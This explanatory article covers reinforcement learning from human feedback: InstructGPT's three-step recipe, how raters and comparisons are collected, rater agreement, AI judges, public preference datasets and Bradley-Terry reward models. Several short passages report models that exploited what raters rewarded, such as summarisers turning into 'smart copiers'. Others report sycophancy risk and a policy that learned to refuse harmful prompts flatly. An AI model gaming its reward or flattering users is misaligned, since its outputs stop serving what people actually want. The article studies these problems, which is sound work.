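# Aligning Language Models to Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

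## How preference training works in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. Another model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF was central to the usual way of training chat assistants when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in 2026 it is one of several training methods.

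### Why predicting text is not enough

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and drawing one token after another from these probabilities produces a passage. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it from the web.

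That objective makes no reference to what a user wants. In an example from OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, GPT-3, the company's main model at the time, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced a list of similar requests, including ones to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This output is useless as an answer, but it is a sensible prediction because the original request could easily have come from a list of exercises.

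Collecting good answers and training the model to imitate them helps, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe two limitations in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Imitation doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym from the human writer's. It also pushes the model to reproduce every example in the data, including the bad ones.

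Another remedy would be to have the computer maximise a formula for a good answer, but nobody has such a formula. Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one, but critics had often complained that it tracks human judgement poorly.

People can often recognise a good result even when they can't define or produce one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people which of two results was better, rather than for a mark out of ten, because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains and the system learned just as much from them.

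### The vocabulary

A *prompt* is the text a user gives the model, and a *response* is what the model writes after it. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. It gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training on example responses, which the policy learns to imitate token by token.

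*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error instead. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At first, the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Each action earns a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was, and the learning algorithm makes actions with higher rewards more likely. After many trials, the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm.

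Language models need a simpler version of this. The thermostat's action changes the temperature it faces next, whereas in standard RLHF a response has no effect on the next prompt. The policy reads one prompt, writes one response and receives one reward for the whole of it. The starting point is different too. The thermostat begins with random behaviour, but a pretrained language model can already write, and careless training could ruin that. So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

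$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

$r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many prompts and responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The developers choose $\beta$. A larger value keeps the policy closer to where it started but limits how much training can increase the reward.

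### One prompt through the three steps

The best-known version of the recipe is the one behind InstructGPT, the model in OpenAI's announcement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe it in full. Suppose the moon-landing prompt goes through all three of its steps. (The responses below are invented; the procedure and the numbers are OpenAI's.)

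**Demonstrations.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, who write and compare responses. A rater reads the prompt and writes a decent answer, perhaps two sentences about astronauts, a rocket and a flag. OpenAI collected these demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After this, the model answers the question instead of extending the list.

**Reward model.** The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt. One is accurate but too technical, mentioning a lunar module's descent stage. Another is simple and friendly but wrongly says the astronauts stayed for a month. A third is short, simple and correct. A rater ranks them from best to worst. In practice, raters ranked four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36.

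The reward model is a language model, here a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, modified to output a single number, the response's score. Training on about 33,000 prompts adjusts the model so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. This training assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). The trained model can then stand in for the raters and score any response to any prompt, including ones that no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning needs such a model because it requires far more judgements than anyone could pay people to make.

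**Reinforcement learning.** The raters take no part in this step. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model from the demonstration step, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and its reward is the reward model's score minus the penalty for straying from the reference model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with high rewards. If simple wording gets a higher reward than talk of descent stages, it becomes more common for this prompt and, ideally, for other prompts that mention a child. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this step. InstructGPT's answer in the announcement is a single sentence about how people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see.

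Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy further. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons used responses from the fine-tuned models, and some used responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI said this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and argued that so little training could teach the model little that was new. In OpenAI's view, it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt.

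### From simulated robots to assistants

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but on much simpler problems. The 2017 work extended the idea to deep neural networks and used feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is far from clear how to write a reward by hand.

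Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and added the KL penalty, which they took from earlier work on dialogue. Five thousand comparisons were enough for matters of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the policies became what the paper calls "smart copiers", which took whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Raters liked the results, but their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Some raters may have used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

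The policy had therefore learned what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues tried to close that gap. They used larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, but much of the change was in how they worked with raters. They sent out comparisons in large batches, gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often raters and researchers agreed. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those written by people.

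Earlier work was restricted to a single task, but OpenAI trained InstructGPT on whatever customers had typed into its test interface. By January 2022 InstructGPT was the default model for OpenAI's paying developers, the first time the company had used its alignment research in its product.

A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version, a general assistant that raters talked to over several turns. Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons, one in which raters asked for help and chose the more helpful response, and one in which they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The two aims conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Anthropic also updated its reward models and policies about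 once a week and had raters compare the new policies' responses, so that new comparisons always reflected the current model. It left out the demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstration step is a convenience and that the core of the method is the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

### Verifiable rewards and the pipelines of 2026

Developers now call all training after pretraining *post-training*. The lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods: SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, so it needs no rater or reward model. For example, a program can compare the final number in a mathematical solution with the known answer, or run the policy's code against tests.

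The balance between the methods has shifted quickly. Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and then a small run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, released two months later, centred on a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Preferences came in during the final round, which added reward models for general requests to the automatic checks. In 2026 several developers have moved to training separate specialists, each with its own SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, but adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about this design.

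How much of the computing goes where is harder to say, because the companies with the strongest models publish little about it. Some others do, and Lambert compares three models by the GPU-hours that went into each stage:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
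| Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (Lambert's estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The figures for R1 and Beam depend on what the developers disclosed. Thinking Machines gave the length of its pretraining run but not the number of chips. GPU-hours also somewhat overstate the computation used in reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of that time generating responses, which involves less arithmetic per hour. Beam is also not a leading model. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that it ranked 11th of 12 on one index of open-weight models.

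The larger companies have disclosed a shift toward reinforcement learning but not its share of training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning recipe that keeps producing steady gains over long runs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued on December 4 that reinforcement learning now drives the gains in capability.

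Only outside estimates are available for how the leading laboratories divide their compute. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as small next to pretraining. A later SemiAnalysis chart, which Lambert reproduces, shows post-training and reinforcement learning rising from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and the 55% includes other kinds of training besides preference training. The disclosures and the estimates agree on the trend, so it is probably real. The exact share inside the leading laboratories is guesswork, and so is how much of it still uses preferences. Lambert describes the big runs as agents practising in about a million simulated environments, which sounds much more like automatic checking than like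 reward models of human taste.

### Tasks that have no check

Human preferences still matter for tasks where nobody can write an automatic check. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate", and a great deal of ordinary use fits that description. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. About three quarters fell into five groups: writing (45.6%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) and summarizing (4.2%). The prompts came from customers of an early test interface, and coding agents have surely changed the mix since, but people still make these requests.

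One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A program can count the ideas but can't tell whether any of them is worth trying. Another prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. A program might confirm that the story includes a seal, but not that the story is good. Even the answer to a mathematics problem is only partly checkable, since the final number can be right while the explanation confuses the student who asked for it.

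A person does not have to judge every response. In Lambert's outline of current post-training, either a reward model or another language model scores the responses. In 2025, SemiAnalysis considered it an open question whether such methods could bring the fast progress seen in mathematics and coding to tasks where answers can't be verified. Either kind of judge is only as good as its agreement with what people actually prefer, and measuring that agreement still requires showing people two responses and asking them to choose.

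## Collecting the comparisons

Many of a reward model's faults come from how developers collected the comparisons it learned from. Developers must choose the prompts, the models that write the responses, the form of the judgement, the judges and their instructions.

### Where the prompts come from

Raters wrote the first prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT because people rarely typed plain instructions into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters invented arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that customers had mentioned when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and put it on its test interface, where customers supplied most of the later prompts. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the reward model's final training set.

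Customers' prompts show what people want from the model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of standard language tasks, such as classification. Raters preferred the outputs of these two models to those of OpenAI's SFT model only 27% and 30% of the time. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which gave OpenAI's model an advantage, but those customers were the people it had to serve.

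A rater judging replies to a stranger's prompt has to guess what the stranger meant. OpenAI told raters to skip prompts that were very unclear. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic avoided the problem by having raters write their own messages. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The prompts then reflected the raters' interests and skills, and the data contained very little code. Having the same person state an opinion and judge the reply to it also risks sycophancy. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a 2026 textbook chapter, lists this as an open question and credits it to the researcher John Schulman.

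### Whose responses, and why they go stale

A fixed set of comparisons becomes less useful as training changes the policy. For the moon-landing prompt, early comparisons might teach the reward model to score an answer above a list of exercises. Once every response is a decent answer, the reward model has to rank good explanations against each other. The early comparisons contain little information about how to do that, so the reward model's scores for the new responses are extrapolations.

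Anthropic dealt with this by continuing to collect comparisons. Its first helpfulness set had 44,000 comparisons of responses from an early model. For another 52,000, it usually sampled 16 responses at a time and showed raters those that an early reward model scored highly. It then collected 22,000 more over about five weeks, using a policy that it updated weekly. The final reward model predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

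Bai and colleagues also tested whether newer data helped beyond adding more data. They trained one policy using the 44,000 early comparisons and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for updating the responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly schedule, because a third of the mixed set came from the 16-response method. They also suspected that their raters had improved over the project.

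Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so a weekly refresh could fill the data with nearly identical responses. Anthropic partly countered this by showing raters responses from several versions of the policy at once.

Fresh data is expensive and awkward to buy. In Lambert's account, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Buyers discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth batch. If a team's training code isn't ready in time, the comparisons it paid for become outdated. In practice, developers accept responses from the same family of models as the policy, even if they don't come from its latest version.

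### Pairs, rankings and scales

InstructGPT's raters first gave each response a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses to the prompt. This is efficient because ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

Those 36 comparisons are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent choices could carry. A rater who misjudges one response can get up to eight comparisons wrong. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so the company had to process each prompt's comparisons as one group.

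Anthropic asked raters to compare pairs of responses, which suits a conversation because the chat can continue from the chosen response. Raters also marked how strong their preference was. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest the same.

A graded scale records how strongly raters prefer a response, but the grades may depend on who manages the raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Raters from Scale AI mostly chose firm grades, while raters from another vendor, Translated, more often called a response slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train raters differently, but the prompts differed too, so the cause isn't clear.

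Allowing ties spares raters from inventing a preference. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped them from the reward model's training. Neither Anthropic's scale nor NVIDIA's had a tie option, but NVIDIA's average ratings sometimes rounded to zero, and NVIDIA left those comparisons out of training too. It also let raters indicate that neither response was valid, and removed any comparison that a single rater marked this way. Lambert points out, though, that a comparison of two wrong answers can still be useful, because the model can learn which is less wrong.

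### Choosing and instructing the raters

OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers'. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these replies out of seven. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify offensive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average score of 6 on the replies, but made the final choice subjectively.

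The raters were a careful but narrow group. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

Anthropic screened its raters less strictly. About 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had produced about 80% of its early data. Anthropic kept those who wrote interesting and varied conversations, expecting good writers to be good judges too. It never filtered workers by how often they agreed with anyone else. Bai and colleagues had tried having workers review each other's conversations, but those who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, so a filter would have penalized the most useful workers.

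NVIDIA needed specialists because a general crowd can't reliably judge a proof or a program. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Its vendors required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages.

OpenAI instructed raters to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The difference could change which of two invented moon-landing answers a rater prefers, the accurate one about a descent stage or the friendly one in which the astronauts stay for a month. A rater labelling training data could reasonably prefer the friendly answer because a six-year-old can follow it. A rater in the final evaluations should usually choose the accurate one, unless they think the friendly answer's error is slight, the stakes are low and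 the answer is much more helpful. The reward model learned from the training labels, so it may have learned to score answers highly despite errors that raters in the final evaluations would penalise.

Researchers can convey a standard through examples as well as through written rules. Ziegler and colleagues also sent their vendor about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. It didn't expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

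Anthropic told raters to choose the *more* harmful response when trying to provoke the model. This was good for finding weaknesses, but the conversations became more harmful as they went on. The data therefore contained hardly any thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and the policy learned to refuse flatly. Bai and colleagues had hoped for "hostage negotiation", in which the model explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. They advised others to have raters choose the better response.

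### What 73% agreement implies

InstructGPT's raters, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test did not produce a more uniform group. Agreement in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work was also about 73%.

This limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that every comparison has a true answer and that each rater independently reports it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

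$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives $p \approx 0.84$, so even a predictor that always gives the true answer would match a single rater's label only 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of labels from raters whose judgements they had trained on and 69.6% of labels from other raters. They predicted a rater's labels about as well as another rater would, but their accuracy was well below 84%.

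The calculation unrealistically assumes that $p$ is the same for every comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons and 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In an extreme case, everyone agrees on 46% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. Agreement is again 73% (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but now no predictor can match a rater more than 73% of the time. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 84%, which puts a reward model at 72.4% between 0.6 and about 12 percentage points below it.

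Majority votes help tell these cases apart. If the disagreements were all coin tosses, a vote among three raters would agree with a researcher no more often than one rater does. If $p$ were constant and researchers were as reliable as raters, a vote should raise agreement from 72% to about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues observed a rise to 77%. The margins of error are a few points wide, but the rise suggests that much of the disagreement was random error and that the ceiling was nearer the top of the range.

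Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons. Yet Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, so a model can be more reliable than the individual raters it learned from.

Errors that raters share don't cancel out. If two raters both believe the same confidently stated mistake, they agree, and the calculation counts them as right. Some comparisons also have no true answer because people want different things, so a predictor given the rater's identity could exceed the ceiling.

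Selecting raters carefully doesn't remove disagreement. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, researchers hired 16 graduates who had correctly judged at least nine of ten easy test pairs. Their average agreement, on a slightly different measure, was 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. NVIDIA's figure was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but NVIDIA measured agreement only after filtering the judgements. It collected three to five per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely. Wang and colleagues give this filtering as one reason the figure is high.

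### Interfaces that make judging easier

Raters probably make some errors because comparing two long answers line by line is tiring. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) argues that researchers have treated the rater's interface as a minor detail, and compares six designs. In the interfaces for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, raters simply read the full texts.

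A newer design, DxHF, uses another language model to break both responses into factual claims. It links similar claims, labels each link with a keyword and fades the claims that matter less to the prompt. The rater can switch back to the full text before choosing. For the moon-landing prompt, this would put the claim about a month-long stay beside the other answer's claim about the same thing, making it easy to notice. However, the rater would depend on the model to extract the right claims, and a list of claims gives little sense of tone or style.

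Another design, for simulated robots, groups similar movements on a chart so that raters can compare whole groups at once. Shi reports that this reduced the work of giving feedback without lowering its quality. Shi helped build both tools, and there is little independent evidence. Lambert describes interface design as more art than science and says there is little research on how small changes affect people's choices.

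### Language models as judges

Another option is to let a language model do the comparing. Anthropic had a reason to try this, because its raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's judgements based on about ten written principles. Their model produced two responses to a provocative prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted one of the principles. People still compared responses for helpfulness, and Anthropic trained a single reward model on both kinds of comparison.

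The approach was attractive partly for its transparency, since anyone can read ten principles but nobody can work out what tens of thousands of comparisons add up to by reading them. Developers can also change a principle without hiring people to relabel the comparisons. The paper acknowledges that automation may obscure how decisions are made, and that the researchers chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

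Raters preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on the earlier human judgements of harm. However, they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and the raters who made the earlier judgements were not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness, which human raters could also have applied.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They trained one reward model on existing human judgements and another on judgements from PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's language models at the time. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judging model tended to favour a response because of its position, so they ran it twice on each pair, swapped the order and averaged the results. People then evaluated the trained policies:

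| Measure | AI judgements | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In head-to-head comparisons, the policy trained on AI judgements beat the one trained on human judgements 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is no detectable difference. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds did no better than using human judgements alone.

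This is strong evidence that AI judgements can replace those of ordinary crowdworkers on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that they can replace experts' judgements. The human judgements in the dialogue comparison came from Anthropic's 2022 data, where raters and researchers agreed only 63% of the time. The policy was also a very small model learning from a much larger judge.

An AI judge's faults can also end up in its labels. Wang and colleagues list several problems with using GPT-4, which labelled some widely used datasets. It favours its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it, and OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of its labels. It also chose correctly only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models, while the best models scored above 95%. The RewardBench results need some caution, because Wang and colleagues also criticise how the test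 was built.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a separate reward model often conflicted with GPT-4's labels in the UltraFeedback dataset and with averaged human ratings in an early NVIDIA dataset. These conflicts don't show whether the reward model or the original labels and ratings were wrong.

Cheap AI judgements make some experiments affordable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which pairs of responses to label, using a language model to score truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Its researchers said they were not trying to replace human judgement completely, and the big laboratories did not seem to be either. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data despite having the strongest models. Lambert writes in 2026 that the mix of human and AI judgements behind the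 latest models is unknown.

### What is publicly available

Most human comparisons stay inside companies. According to Lambert, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers can still choose from several public collections of human judgements:

| Dataset | Size | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | about 160,000 comparisons collected | crowd workers |
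| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | two experts and two crowd workers for each |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA, March 2025) | 40,476 comparisons | three to five raters for each, specialists for some subjects |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | people in 75 countries |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | 128,287 comparisons | people voting on pairs of models |

Anthropic's set is old, and its responses come from models that are weak by current standards, but *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls it a standard benchmark. MultiPref, described in *ResponseRank* (2025), lets researchers compare expert and crowd-worker judgments of the same responses. PRISM covers 21 models, and its designers wanted to study how preferences vary between people and cultures, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). The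 votes in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* cover 53 models and include ties.

HelpSteer3-Preference is the most useful of these for training a general assistant because it covers code, science and 13 languages besides English. Its prompts come from public logs of real chatbot conversations, but its responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A developer using it in 2026 would therefore be training on comparisons of text that the current policy would probably never produce.

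Later releases are more specialised. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists two from 2025 that are relevant to writing. LitBench takes its preferences from readers' upvotes on social media. WPB covers fiction, poetry, scripts and business documents, and combines human and AI judgements.

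## Training a reward model on the comparisons

A comparison records which of two responses a rater preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response on its own. Researchers usually train the reward model to assign these numbers using a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, a response's score is $r$, and the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is:

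$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a simple account of how a rater chooses. The rater perceives the quality of each response with some random error, so A seems to be worth $r(A) + \varepsilon_A$ and B seems to be worth $r(B) + \varepsilon_B$. The rater picks whichever seems better, so they pick A whenever $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $r(A) - r(B)$. If the two errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of picking A is exactly $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$.

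Training looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of each choice's probability and reversing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise. For one comparison it is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the short, simple answer about the moon landing a score of 1.2 and the technical answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the simple answer is 0.73. If the rater did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater preferred the technical answer, which had a predicted chance of 0.27, the loss is 1.31.

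The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the scores. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(\text{chosen})} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(\text{rejected})} = 1-p$$

Each step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down equally hard, and it pushes harder when the reward model had given the rater's choice a lower probability. In the example, the size of the push is 0.27 if the rater chose the simple answer and 0.73 if the rater chose the technical one.

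Now suppose 100 raters judge this pair and 73 choose the simple answer. Their 73 pushes of 0.27 cancel the 27 pushes of 0.73 in the other direction, and the difference stays at 1. The scores therefore reflect how many raters preferred each response, as well as which one won. If all 100 raters agree, nothing cancels, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart without limit. The same is true of a pair with only one label, which is the usual case. The gap is limited mainly because one network has to fit many other comparisons at the same time, and because developers stop training early, traditionally after one pass through the data. One pass may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list the 18 best reward models from their own training runs, and eight of them had two passes.

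### What the data leave undetermined

Adding 5 to both scores in the example changes neither the probability nor the loss. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the reward model could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and fit the data equally well. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether a moon-landing answer that scores 1.2 is better than a short story that scores 0.8, and the difference between their scores is a by-product of training.

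Zeng and colleagues note that the scores become unique once the score of one reference answer is known. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a weaker constraint, shifting all the scores by one constant so that the raters' demonstrations averaged zero. This doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, but that matters little for reinforcement learning, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses training favors.

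### The network and its batches

InstructGPT's reward model started as a copy of the SFT model. OpenAI removed the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and replaced it with a layer that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the values in the internal state, often the state at the end of the response. For a model the size of Meta's LLaMA 7B, the state is a list of 4,096 values. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their statistical survey of RLHF that fitting only the new layer's weights would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' internal states. In practice, training adjusts the whole network.

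A reward model gets much of its ability from the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematics better than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Larger reward models can also be unstable to train, which is partly why OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

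A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and each response appears in $K-1$ of them. If developers shuffle all the pairs into one dataset, a response from a ranking of nine can contribute to eight separate updates in a single pass. This caused OpenAI's reward model to overfit when the company tried shuffling the pairs. Developers can combine the eight updates into one by keeping all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch and averaging their losses. This also takes less compute, because the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs. The averaging keeps a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

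### Testing a reward model

Developers can test a reward model before they train any policy on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the benefits of learning the reward separately. The simplest test is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. InstructGPT's 72.4% is one such figure. However, the test treats the raters' choices as correct, so it doesn't detect errors that the reward model shares with the raters.

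Benchmarks try to avoid this by using responses whose quality the researchers have checked. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must score the one good response higher than three bad ones. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased requests from real chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them in training. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties".

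The ties area covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. Malik and colleagues also check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. In their June 2025 results, the top reward model averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

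### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Reward models are meant to improve a language model's responses, and benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well they do this in one use, best-of-n sampling. The language model generates several responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one to keep. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

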